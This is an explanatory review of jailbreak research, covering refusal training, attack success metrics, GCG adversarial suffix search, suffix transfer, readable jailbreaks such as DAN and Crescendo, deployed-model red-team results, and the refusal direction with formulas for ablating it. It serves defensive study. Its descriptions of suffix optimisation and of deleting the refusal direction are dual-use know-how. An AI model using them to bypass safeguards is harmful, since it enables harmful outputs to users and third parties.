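# Using mechanistic interpretability to find and repair jailbreak weaknesses in language models

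## Jailbreaks, refusal training and the idea of an internal repair

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Some researchers now use it to find the parts of a model that jailbreaks act on, then use what they find to make the model harder to jailbreak. The usual remedy is to collect successful attacks and train the model to refuse them, whereas an internal repair would fix the weakness inside the model that those attacks exploit.

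### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches it to predict the next token. At this stage it is called a base model, and it will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it further with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate answers that people wrote, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, and a reward based on human preferences makes it more likely to write the kind people prefer.

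Refusal training produces very uniform refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a mild example of a jailbreak. GPT-4 declined to say what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign, but it answered when the same question came with an instruction to begin the reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. In the paper's definition, an attacker who wants an answer to a forbidden prompt P submits a modified prompt P′ and succeeds if the reply is on topic for P. The modification can be a role play, an unusual encoding of the text or an adversarial suffix, which is a usually unreadable string found by automated search and added after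 the request.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At every token the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer adds something to it. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, write the update, leaving out some normalisation, as

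new vector at token j = old vector at token j + attention output + MLP output.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Attention is the only part that moves information from one token to another. It consists of many attention heads. Each head transforms the vectors of earlier tokens, multiplies each by a weight between 0 and 1, and adds the results to the current token's vector. Because the attention output is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each stretch of the prompt contributed to it.

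Chat software adds chat-template tokens to each message to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The last of these tokens comes directly before the reply, and the model predicts the reply's first token from the vector at that position. Much jailbreak research therefore focuses on this position.

### Correlation and cause

Activations are the values that these vectors and components take on a given prompt. The easiest way to study them is to look for patterns. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the markers of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reading the activations there. A linear classifier could tell harmful from harmless text much more clearly at those markers than at the ordinary words of the answer. This correlation shows that information about harm is present at the markers, but a model may carry such information and still write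 the harmful answer. Researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out whether the rest of the network uses that information.

The broadest intervention is ablation, in which researchers remove or block a component, or a direction in the residual stream, and see what changes. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Attention knockout is a narrower form that blocks attention between two groups of tokens and leaves the rest of the model intact. Ben-Tov and colleagues used it to find which paths successful jailbreaks needed. They blocked attention from the suffix to one later stretch of text at a time and counted how often the attack then failed.

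Activation patching tests whether particular activations are sufficient to cause a jailbreak. Researchers copy them from a run where the attack succeeded into a run where it fails, and check whether the model now complies. By repeating this with different activations, they can try to isolate a circuit, a small subgraph of the model's components that reproduces one behaviour.

Interventions can also mislead, because a model that writes nonsense gives no harmful answers. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) ablated a circuit they had tied to jailbreaks. The model produced nonsense when the circuit was ablated for the whole answer, so they had to restrict the ablation to the first token. A drop in attack success therefore means little until someone has checked that the model still works.

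Finding and repairing weaknesses inside a model requires white-box access, the ability to read and change its weights and activations. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies. Developers always have white-box access to their own models, and anyone can get it for a model with published weights. Attackers without it can still build an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one, which researchers call a transfer attack.

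### How researchers score an attack

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behaviour y as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where x₁ to x_N are the attack prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and the judge c returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The number depends heavily on which requests go in and on what c is.

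Jailbreak studies often use three sets of test requests. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), contains 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings. An attack succeeds on an instruction if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, and on a string if the model reproduces it exactly. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) criticised the instructions as repetitive and sometimes ill-posed; by their count, 24 of 520 ask how to make a bomb. HarmBench is broader, with 510 behaviours, 110 of which involve images, and a test set that researchers may not use to tune attacks or defences. StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues' benchmark, has 313 questions that leading models refused and whose answers a grader can check against facts.

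The first judges searched the answer for stock refusal phrases and counted everything else as a success. Mazeika and colleagues found that under such rules the permitted length of the answer alone could change ASR by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and trained a classifier, based on Llama 2 13B, as the judge. StrongREJECT instead has a language model grade each answer on a rubric:

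score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms range from 0 to 1, so an answer that agrees enthusiastically but contains nothing useful scores close to zero. Such empty jailbreaks are common because prompts that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable. On 1,361 answers that people had rated, string matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. HarmBench's classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric were each off by about 0.01.

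Studies differ on how far these better judges can be trusted. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, a single-author comparison on 400 human-labelled answers, put StrongREJECT's accuracy at 89.5% and HarmBench's at 88.3%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 answers to attacks, all of which StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had marked as harmful, and found that human raters agreed on only 1,437 of them, about 22%. On a balanced subset, four other judges, including HarmBench's, did little better than chance on average. The two results are compatible because Mu's set includes plain refusals, which are easy to grade, whereas one judge had already marked all 6,642 answers as harmful. But strong attacks produce hard cases like these, especially attacks that sample thousands of answers and keep those the judge marks as harmful.

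The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites one attack whose success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a model judge. Success rates also depend on the counting rule. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes average success over repeated attempts, success on any of N attempts, and success with any of several attacks. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the best single attack on Claude v1.3 succeeded on 84% of 32 prompts, and counting success with any of 28 attacks raised this to 100%. A gap of a few points between two defences in different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

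### Why safety training fails

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations that most later work still starts from. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. In the stop-sign case, the request for a cheerful opening is harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal would be very unusual text after such an opening. To test this, Wei and colleagues replaced the cheerful opening with a neutral greeting. The success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%, as predicted, though with 32 prompts this is about seven successes against two.

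Their other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 could read requests in a text encoding that was presumably in its pretraining data, and it answered 34% of the harmful ones. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand the same prompts. GPT-4's ability to read the encoding was also what made it vulnerable, and the three researchers concluded that scale alone would not remove this weakness.

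These models are long out of date, and the evidence came entirely from their prompts and replies. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they had only indirect confirmation and suggested that mechanistic interpretability might supply more. Little had changed two years later, when *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and said the causes were insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model resists one at a time, and its evidence also comes from prompts and replies.

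Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. When they forced the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They also compared the predictions of base and safety-trained models at each token of harmful answers, and found that these differed sharply at the start and much less later on.

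Training can stop at the opening of an answer because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If the first factor is zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor is still 1. Neither training on example answers nor RLHF corrects this. People who write example answers do not begin them with harmful instructions and then refuse, and in RLHF a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the bad openings that would be penalized. So once an attacker gets the model past the opening, little stops it from continuing. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it in 42.1% of cases.

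The same team then tried to repair the weakness by fine-tuning the model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and breaks off into a refusal, together with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. The success rate of attacks that supplied five tokens dropped to 2.8%. The success rate of an adversarial-suffix attack fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary helpfulness, fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting training examples in a staged order also extends the effect of safety training further into the answer. This method suppressed unsafe tokens 20 to 100 positions into the answer about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

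This is encouraging for anyone who wants to repair a diagnosed weakness, but the repair changed behaviour at certain positions in the text. It remained unknown which heads or directions inside the network allowed the bad opening, and the suffix attack still worked nearly one time in five.

### Five premises of an internal repair

A further proposal is to harden a model at a place that interpretability work has linked to jailbreaks. This depends on five premises, each of which can fail independently of the others.

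1. The weakness has an internal location that researchers can find. Knocking out the proposed heads, circuit or direction should stop the jailbreak, and patching it into a failed attack should restore it. The premise is false if the attack survives the knockout, or if removing randomly chosen parts of the same size works equally well.

2. Different attacks and models share the weakness. One candidate is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. If a repair derived from suffix attacks does nothing against role play, or the mechanism disappears in the next checkpoint (a particular set of trained weights), then each attack or model needs its own repair and most of the appeal is gone.

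3. Developers can repair it at an acceptable cost. The costs to measure are lost capability and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Mehrbod and colleagues did not test their ablation on harmless tasks, so their result leaves this premise open. It fails if every change large enough to stop jailbreaks also does damage that users would not put up with.

4. The repair survives an attacker who adapts to it. Claude v1.3 is the cautionary case. It refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and yet for every prompt in their set some other attack worked. A repair fails in the same way if an attacker who knows about it can restore the old success rate by a different internal route.

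5. The result beats training on attacks alone. Behavioural adversarial training teaches a model to refuse prompts that an attack has altered, and needs no knowledge of the model's insides. Suppose it reaches the same robustness with the same data, computing budget and loss of usefulness, under the same judge and counting rule. Then the interpretability work may have explained jailbreaks correctly and still have added nothing to the defence.

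## Universal adversarial suffixes

Adversarial suffixes are a convenient place to start testing these premises. An automated search can produce hundreds of them without altering the request, so researchers can easily compare what different suffixes do inside a model. Some suffixes, called universal, also work on requests, and perhaps on models, that were not used in the search. How widely they work affects how much a single repair could cover.

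### How the search finds a suffix

The best-known search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its reply by agreeing and restating the request, since a model that has begun this way usually goes on to comply. It does not target a particular harmful answer, because a request has many possible answers and a suffix tuned to produce one of them would probably be useless for the next request.

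The restatement matters because a suffix can easily produce an agreeable opening without a harmful answer. For example, the model would also open agreeably if the suffix were an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke.

If x is the request, s the suffix and y the affirmative opening, the search tries to minimise the loss

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s),

where p is the probability that the model gives to y. To find a suffix that serves several requests, the search adds up the losses for all of them. It can add up losses over several models in the same way.

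Adversarial suffixes are hard to optimise because an attacker has to swap whole tokens. In an attack on an image classifier, the attacker can change every pixel very slightly and follow the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the input changes. GCG uses the gradient only to guess which token swaps might lower the loss. It then runs the model on a sample of those swaps, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats. Computing the gradient requires white-box access. The suffixes usually look like noise because nothing in the procedure favours readable text.

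### Three meanings of "universal"

The word comes from image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single, nearly invisible changes that made a neural network misclassify most of the images they were added to. The same changes also worked well against other networks. "Universal" thus became associated with two different findings, one about many inputs and the other about many networks. In language models it can stand for three separate claims:

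- One suffix works on many requests put to the same model. This is universality in the narrow sense, and researchers measure it as the share of unseen harmful requests on which the suffix succeeds.
- One suffix works on models other than the one it was made for, which is transfer.
- One suffix still works on the same model after its developer has retrained it.

A suffix that stops working after retraining is poor evidence that the weakness has gone, because an attacker with the new weights can search for a new suffix.

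The 2023 paper gave strong evidence that a single suffix can work on requests it was not optimized for. Zou and colleagues searched for one suffix using 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, and on 84% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The rates on the original 25 were only slightly higher, at 100% and 88%. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that tries swaps at only one position in the suffix at a time, reached 35% on the new requests to the Llama model.

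### The dispute over transfer

More alarmingly, the researchers claimed that these suffixes also broke commercial models whose weights they had never seen. They made suffixes using Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open chat models, and sent them with 388 harmful requests to five closed models.

| Target model | Request alone | With one suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | With any of four suffixes |
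|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column favors the attacker, who gets four tries at each request. The PaLM 2 figure does so even more, because an attempt succeeded if any of eight sampled answers complied. Even so, a string found on small open models raised GPT-3.5's compliance from almost nothing to nearly half. Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT models might be easier targets because Vicuna was trained on data from ChatGPT. They also found that transfer improved during the first half of a search and then declined, although the loss on the source models did not go back up. The later token swaps seem to have fitted quirks of those models.

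Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, put the transfer claim to a broader test on 13 open models. They repeated the search with the same combinations of source models, made three suffixes for each combination, and measured how much each suffix added to the success rate of the bare request:

ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the suffix − ASR without it).

The search and the test used the same requests, so unfamiliar requests cannot explain a failure. Some suffixes transferred to two of the open chat models, MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain in attack success was zero. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 13B model of the same family. Suffixes often failed even on the model they were made for. Three suffixes made for the 13B Llama model raised the attack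 success rate on that model by an average of only 4 points.

The resistant models had all received safety training based on preferences between answers, through RLHF or a related method called direct preference optimisation. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to break, but this did not show in ordinary testing. Meade and colleagues trained one such model on the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. With no attack, it gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five test sets, compared with 0.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Yet they found that imitation-trained models as a group were highly susceptible and took fewer search steps to break. Preference training does not guarantee resistance, since later work has found effective suffixes for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, whose developers also used it.

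The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they do not claim that transferable suffixes cannot exist. Much of the difference comes from what each paper counted. For open models, Zou and colleagues reported the best of three suffixes, whereas Meade and colleagues reported the average of three. The best result is a fair measure of danger, because an attacker needs only one suffix that works. The average is more informative about whether models share a weakness, because transfer has to be typical to show that. Meade and colleagues also judged answers with Llama-Guard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful content, rather than by searching for refusal phrases as Zou and colleagues did, and they limited each answer to 64 tokens.

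Adversarial suffixes transfer between some pairs of models, but not reliably. This transfer is weak evidence that different models share a weakness, and a repair developed on one model may not work on another.

Neither paper's transfer tests compare one suffix on the same model before and after further training, so they do not show whether a suffix still works after retraining. The results on closed models do not show this either, even though developers update these models often. As Meade and colleagues point out, a company may have patched its model against known suffixes without saying so, or put filters around it. Comparing the two Llama models does not answer the question, because they differ in size and come from separate pretraining runs. They may therefore differ in ways that two checkpoints from one run would not.

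### Suffixes made for a single request

Zou and colleagues searched for each universal suffix using 25 requests at once, so it is not very surprising that the suffixes worked on other requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues removed this explanation by using a single AdvBench request for each search. They made 1,200 suffixes this way for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions from AdvBench and StrongREJECT, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. A suffix's universality score was its success rate across the 741 instructions.

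Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions (about 15). The strongest worked on 20 to 60% (roughly 150 to 445), although the search had used only one instruction.

How often a suffix works on other requests depends heavily on the model. In a smaller test with ten training requests and three repetitions, the average suffix worked on 11.2% of instructions for Gemma-2-2B, 35.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The test also included suffixes made from all ten requests together, which is the usual way to make a universal suffix. No single-request suffix beat these on Gemma, but about a third did on Qwen and more than a third did on Llama. Searching over many requests may help, but a suffix can evidently become universal without it.

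The exact percentages warrant caution. Unlike ΔASR, the universality score does not subtract requests that the model would have answered anyway, so a score of 2% might partly reflect instructions that the model was barely refusing. The judge was StrongREJECT's fine-tuned classifier, which is unreliable on hard cases. But neither problem easily explains a gap between 2% and 60%, because every suffix was tested with the same instructions and judge.

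This gap between strong and weak suffixes is the main reason to look inside the model. All 1,200 suffixes came from the same search method with the same kind of goal, so the goal cannot explain why some generalise so much better than others. Reading the suffixes does not help either, because they are unintelligible. The instructions cover many subjects, so a trick that depended on the wording of the original request should fail on nearly all of them. A strong suffix must therefore change the model's processing in a way that works across many different requests.

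Ben-Tov and colleagues strengthened the case for this with an experiment in which they supplied the beginning of an affirmative reply themselves and let the model continue. A suffix that worked only by producing that beginning should then have made no difference. Many suffixes still raised the success rate above that of random strings, so they had an effect beyond the one the search's loss function measured.

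Researchers have proposed different explanations of how universal suffixes work inside a model. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) compared texts as vectors and found that universal triggers lay close to the harmful text they had been trained to produce, and to other text with a similar meaning. It proposed that a string that looks like gibberish to a person may be meaningful to the model. This could explain why a trigger brings out one kind of harmful text, but it fits less well with suffixes that work on hundreds of unrelated requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead link universality to how strongly a suffix dominates the information that reaches the last tokens before the reply. A third possibility is that a model refuses many kinds of request through one internal signal. Anything that weakens that signal would then work on all of them, but developers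 would also have only one signal to protect.

### Readable universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak can be readable text. Kumari's Business Standard article *Explained* describes two attacks of this kind. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a prompt meant to make ChatGPT ignore its safety rules. Crescendo begins with harmless questions and gradually moves towards forbidden material, often in fewer than ten exchanges. An attacker can reuse either approach on many subjects.

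Such prompts differ from GCG suffixes in ways that matter for defence. Their wording suggests why they might work. A role play, for instance, gives the model an instruction that competes with its safety training. An attacker can write one without access to the weights. They also look like ordinary text, whereas suffixes look unnatural enough that several researchers have proposed filtering them out before they reach the model. A repair that stopped every GCG suffix could therefore leave a model open to the jailbreaks that people are most likely to try on a commercial product. Whether the two kinds of attack exploit the same internal weakness has to be tested separately.

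### Universal jailbreaks in deployed models

The most systematic official evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, often in partnership with their developers. Its testers may use any method. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests for a given model. The attack need not work on other models. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

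Finding these jailbreaks had become much harder in some cases. The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, while experts spent more than 7 hours developing a new attack on the later one. This comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, put the effort at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The institute also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation). The effort a company put into its defences seemed to matter much more.

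Tests in 2026 continued to find universal jailbreaks in new models. In February the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates them against the best-defended systems, so automated search also threatens systems other than small open models. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop an attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

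OpenAI reports using over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of OpenAI's system card, the institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks.

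In a public comparison that July, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts an attack as universal only if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks or chemical weapons. None of the Gemma suffixes in Ben-Tov and colleagues' survey would meet that threshold on the survey's mixed set of instructions. FAR.AI built its attacks by combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each model (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

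Two other models did far worse. The tests found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of about $58 each, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. FAR.AI estimates that finding one for either of the two models that resisted the tests would cost more than $14,000.

GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to these attacks is consistent with the institute's findings, because OpenAI had already mitigated the attacks that the institute reported, and FAR.AI tested a basic set of known techniques, deliberately holding some others back. FAR.AI says that the absence of a universal jailbreak on its leaderboard does not certify a model as secure. Its search shows that low-effort, familiar attacks are no longer enough against the best-defended models. The institute's work shows what specialists could still find before launch. These results do not cover GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model.

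According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a draft rating scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a jailbreak one score for the range of cyber attacks it unlocks and another for how easy it is to discover. The phrase "universal jailbreak" tends to obscure this distinction, since a jailbreak can be very broad and still take a specialist days to find.

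These figures come from tests of whole products, in which separate programs may filter prompts, check answers and monitor users, so they don't directly measure weaknesses inside a model. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find, the model may have become more robust, or it may be as weak as before behind a better filter. The distinction matters a great deal for models with published weights, because anyone running one can switch off the filters, leaving only the model's own refusals. The institute warns that basic techniques can remove those too, with few resources.

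## The refusal direction and what jailbreaks do to it

The refusal direction is the best-studied candidate for a single internal signal behind many kinds of refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. There is good evidence that refusal depends on this direction, but weaker evidence that jailbreaks work by acting on it or that refusal involves nothing else.

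### How to find a direction and remove it

Researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. For each request they record the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position, usually among the chat-template tokens just before the reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages, so papers call this the difference-in-means method:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

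Dividing r by its own length gives a unit vector r̂. The dot product r̂ · h measures how far an activation vector h extends along this direction, and subtracting that part removes the direction from h:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂.

Each combination of layer and position gives a different candidate direction. Researchers keep the one that best produces refusals when added and best prevents them when removed (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Surface Alignment*).

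Real activation vectors have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful requests average (3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so r̂ = (1, 0) and only the first coordinate matters for refusal. Zeroing the component along r̂ moves a harmful request from (2.8, 1.2) to (0, 1.2).

Zeroing can overshoot. Harmless requests in the example average 1 on the first coordinate, so the model may never have met a value of 0 in ordinary use. The alternative is to set the coordinate to the harmless average, which gives (1, 1.2):

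h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂ + (r̂ · μ_harmless) r̂.

This correction matters in practice. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, 2024) found that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmless requests have values far from zero along the refusal direction. In early trials, setting those values to zero noticeably damaged performance. The values are closer to zero in Gemma-2B, which Arditi and colleagues had used, and this may be why they did not report the problem. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, 2024) tested a similar correction on ten models. It also worked on models that produced incoherent text after plain removal.

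### Removing and adding the direction

To test whether refusal depends on the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues removed it at every layer and token position, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. They then added it at a single layer to test whether it is enough to cause refusal, and the models refused even harmless requests. Both results held across the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

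The team then made the removal permanent by editing the weights so that no component could write to the direction. On HarmBench requests, the edited Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), but 22.6% of the time with Meta's default one, which tells the model to be safe. Written instructions could therefore still make the model refuse many requests after the direction was removed.

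Other researchers have repeated the removal test. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on how models describe minds, used the method to disable safety training in three models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Attack success rose from 2–8% to 77–100%. Yu and colleagues found a smaller effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where removal raised attack success on HarmBench and AdvBench requests from 10.4% to 53.3%. On Gemma-7B, it rose from 28.7% to 92.8%. The two papers used different requests and judges, so the gap between their results may not mean much, but a single direction evidently does not account for refusals equally well in every setting.

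Removing the refusal direction usually does little damage to a model's other abilities. The one known exception is performance on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that removing the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores on all seven models tested. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8.

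This is good evidence that researchers can find an internal location for refusal. It is also bad news for models with published weights, because anyone can calculate the direction from a few hundred prompts and delete it. But these interventions act directly on activations or weights, while a jailbreak prompt can only change the text that the model reads and might get past refusal in some other way.

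### Which way jailbreaks push the model

Arditi and colleagues did look at a jailbreak, and found that an adversarial suffix suppressed the refusal direction. That analysis covered a single suffix on a single model. Yu and colleagues examined four kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, starting from 400 HarmBench requests:

- GCG, the suffix search;
- PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request;
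- AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm;
- a fixed set of jailbreak templates written by people.

For the prompts that succeeded, they calculated how far the attack had moved the model's average activation:

s = mean of h(attacked prompt) − mean of h(original prompt).

They then computed the cosine between s and −r. A cosine of 1 means the attack moved activations directly opposite to the refusal direction, and 0 means it moved them at right angles to it. If a jailbreak in the two-dimensional example moves the harmful request from (2.8, 1.2) to (1.2, 1.5), the shift s is (−1.6, 0.3). Its cosine with −r, which is (−1, 0), is 1.6 / √(1.6² + 0.3²), or about 0.98.

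All four attacks moved activations against the refusal direction in all three models, except in the earliest layers. The cosines were well above those for a control direction made by splitting the same prompts at random. Xie and colleagues also found that jailbreak prompts lowered the similarity between the activations and the refusal direction.

On its own, this shift is limited evidence of how jailbreaks work. Yu and colleagues included only attacks that had worked, and they measured the activations just before the model replied. At that point, successful jailbreaks and harmless requests are alike in that the model is going to answer both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this objection to similar geometric comparisons in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. A jailbreak that worked in a completely different way might well produce the same shift.

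Yu and colleagues therefore also reran the successful jailbreaks with the refusal coordinate reset to its average on the original harmful requests. In the example, this would move the jailbroken request from (1.2, 1.5) to (3, 1.5), leaving the attack's other changes in place. Attack success fell sharply for all four attacks on all three models.

The result shows that these jailbreaks need a low value on the refusal coordinate, but not that they begin by lowering it. Adding the direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it should stop most jailbreaks, whatever had lowered it. Yu and colleagues did not report the obvious control, which is to hold the coordinate at the same value on harmless requests and count the refusals. They reported that scores on two tests of general ability barely changed, going from 65.9 to 65.5 on one of them for Llama-3-8B. But the paper describes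 the intervention behind these scores both as restoring the direction and as ablating it, so it is unclear which one left the model's abilities intact.

### Whether removal is the worst case

Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst disturbance anyone could apply to the model's activations. Adversarial training works best when the model practises against the worst case, but finding that case normally requires a search that takes a lot of computation. If the claim is right, developers could skip the search and remove the refusal direction instead. The paper's training method, ReFAT, relies on this shortcut.

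To test the claim, the team disturbed the activations with 99 random vectors and with the refusal direction, all of the same length. They ranked these by how far each one shifted the model from refusing towards complying. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. (The ranking formula, as printed, adds the direction where the argument needs it subtracted, which is probably a slip.)

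A comparison with random vectors is a very weak test in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a typical random vector has a cosine of about 0.016 with the most damaging direction, and the highest cosine among 99 random vectors would be only about 0.04. If the effect of a small disturbance is roughly proportional to this cosine, a direction with a cosine of 0.1 would almost always do more damage than any of the 99 random vectors, but only a tenth of the maximum possible damage.

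Research on ordinary classifiers shows how much larger random noise must be than worst-case noise to change a model's answer. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that the factor is about √d for a linear classifier with d dimensions. In a worked case with 2,500 dimensions, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) puts the factor at 15 or more. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) describes conditions under which the chance of randomly sampling a harmful disturbance shrinks exponentially as d grows. A language model is not a linear classifier, so the exact factors do not carry over, but the warning about random baselines still applies.

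A fair test would search for the most damaging vector of the same length and compare it with the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues did something close to this. They used gradient descent to adjust a random vector until the model answered harmful requests when the vector was removed and refused harmless ones when it was added. The search also penalised any change in the model's answers to harmless requests. The optimised direction did about as well as the difference-in-means direction when each was removed from the activations. When they subtracted a fixed amount of each instead, the optimised direction broke more refusals on average, although the search had not trained it for subtraction. The difference-in-means direction is therefore probably not the most damaging vector.

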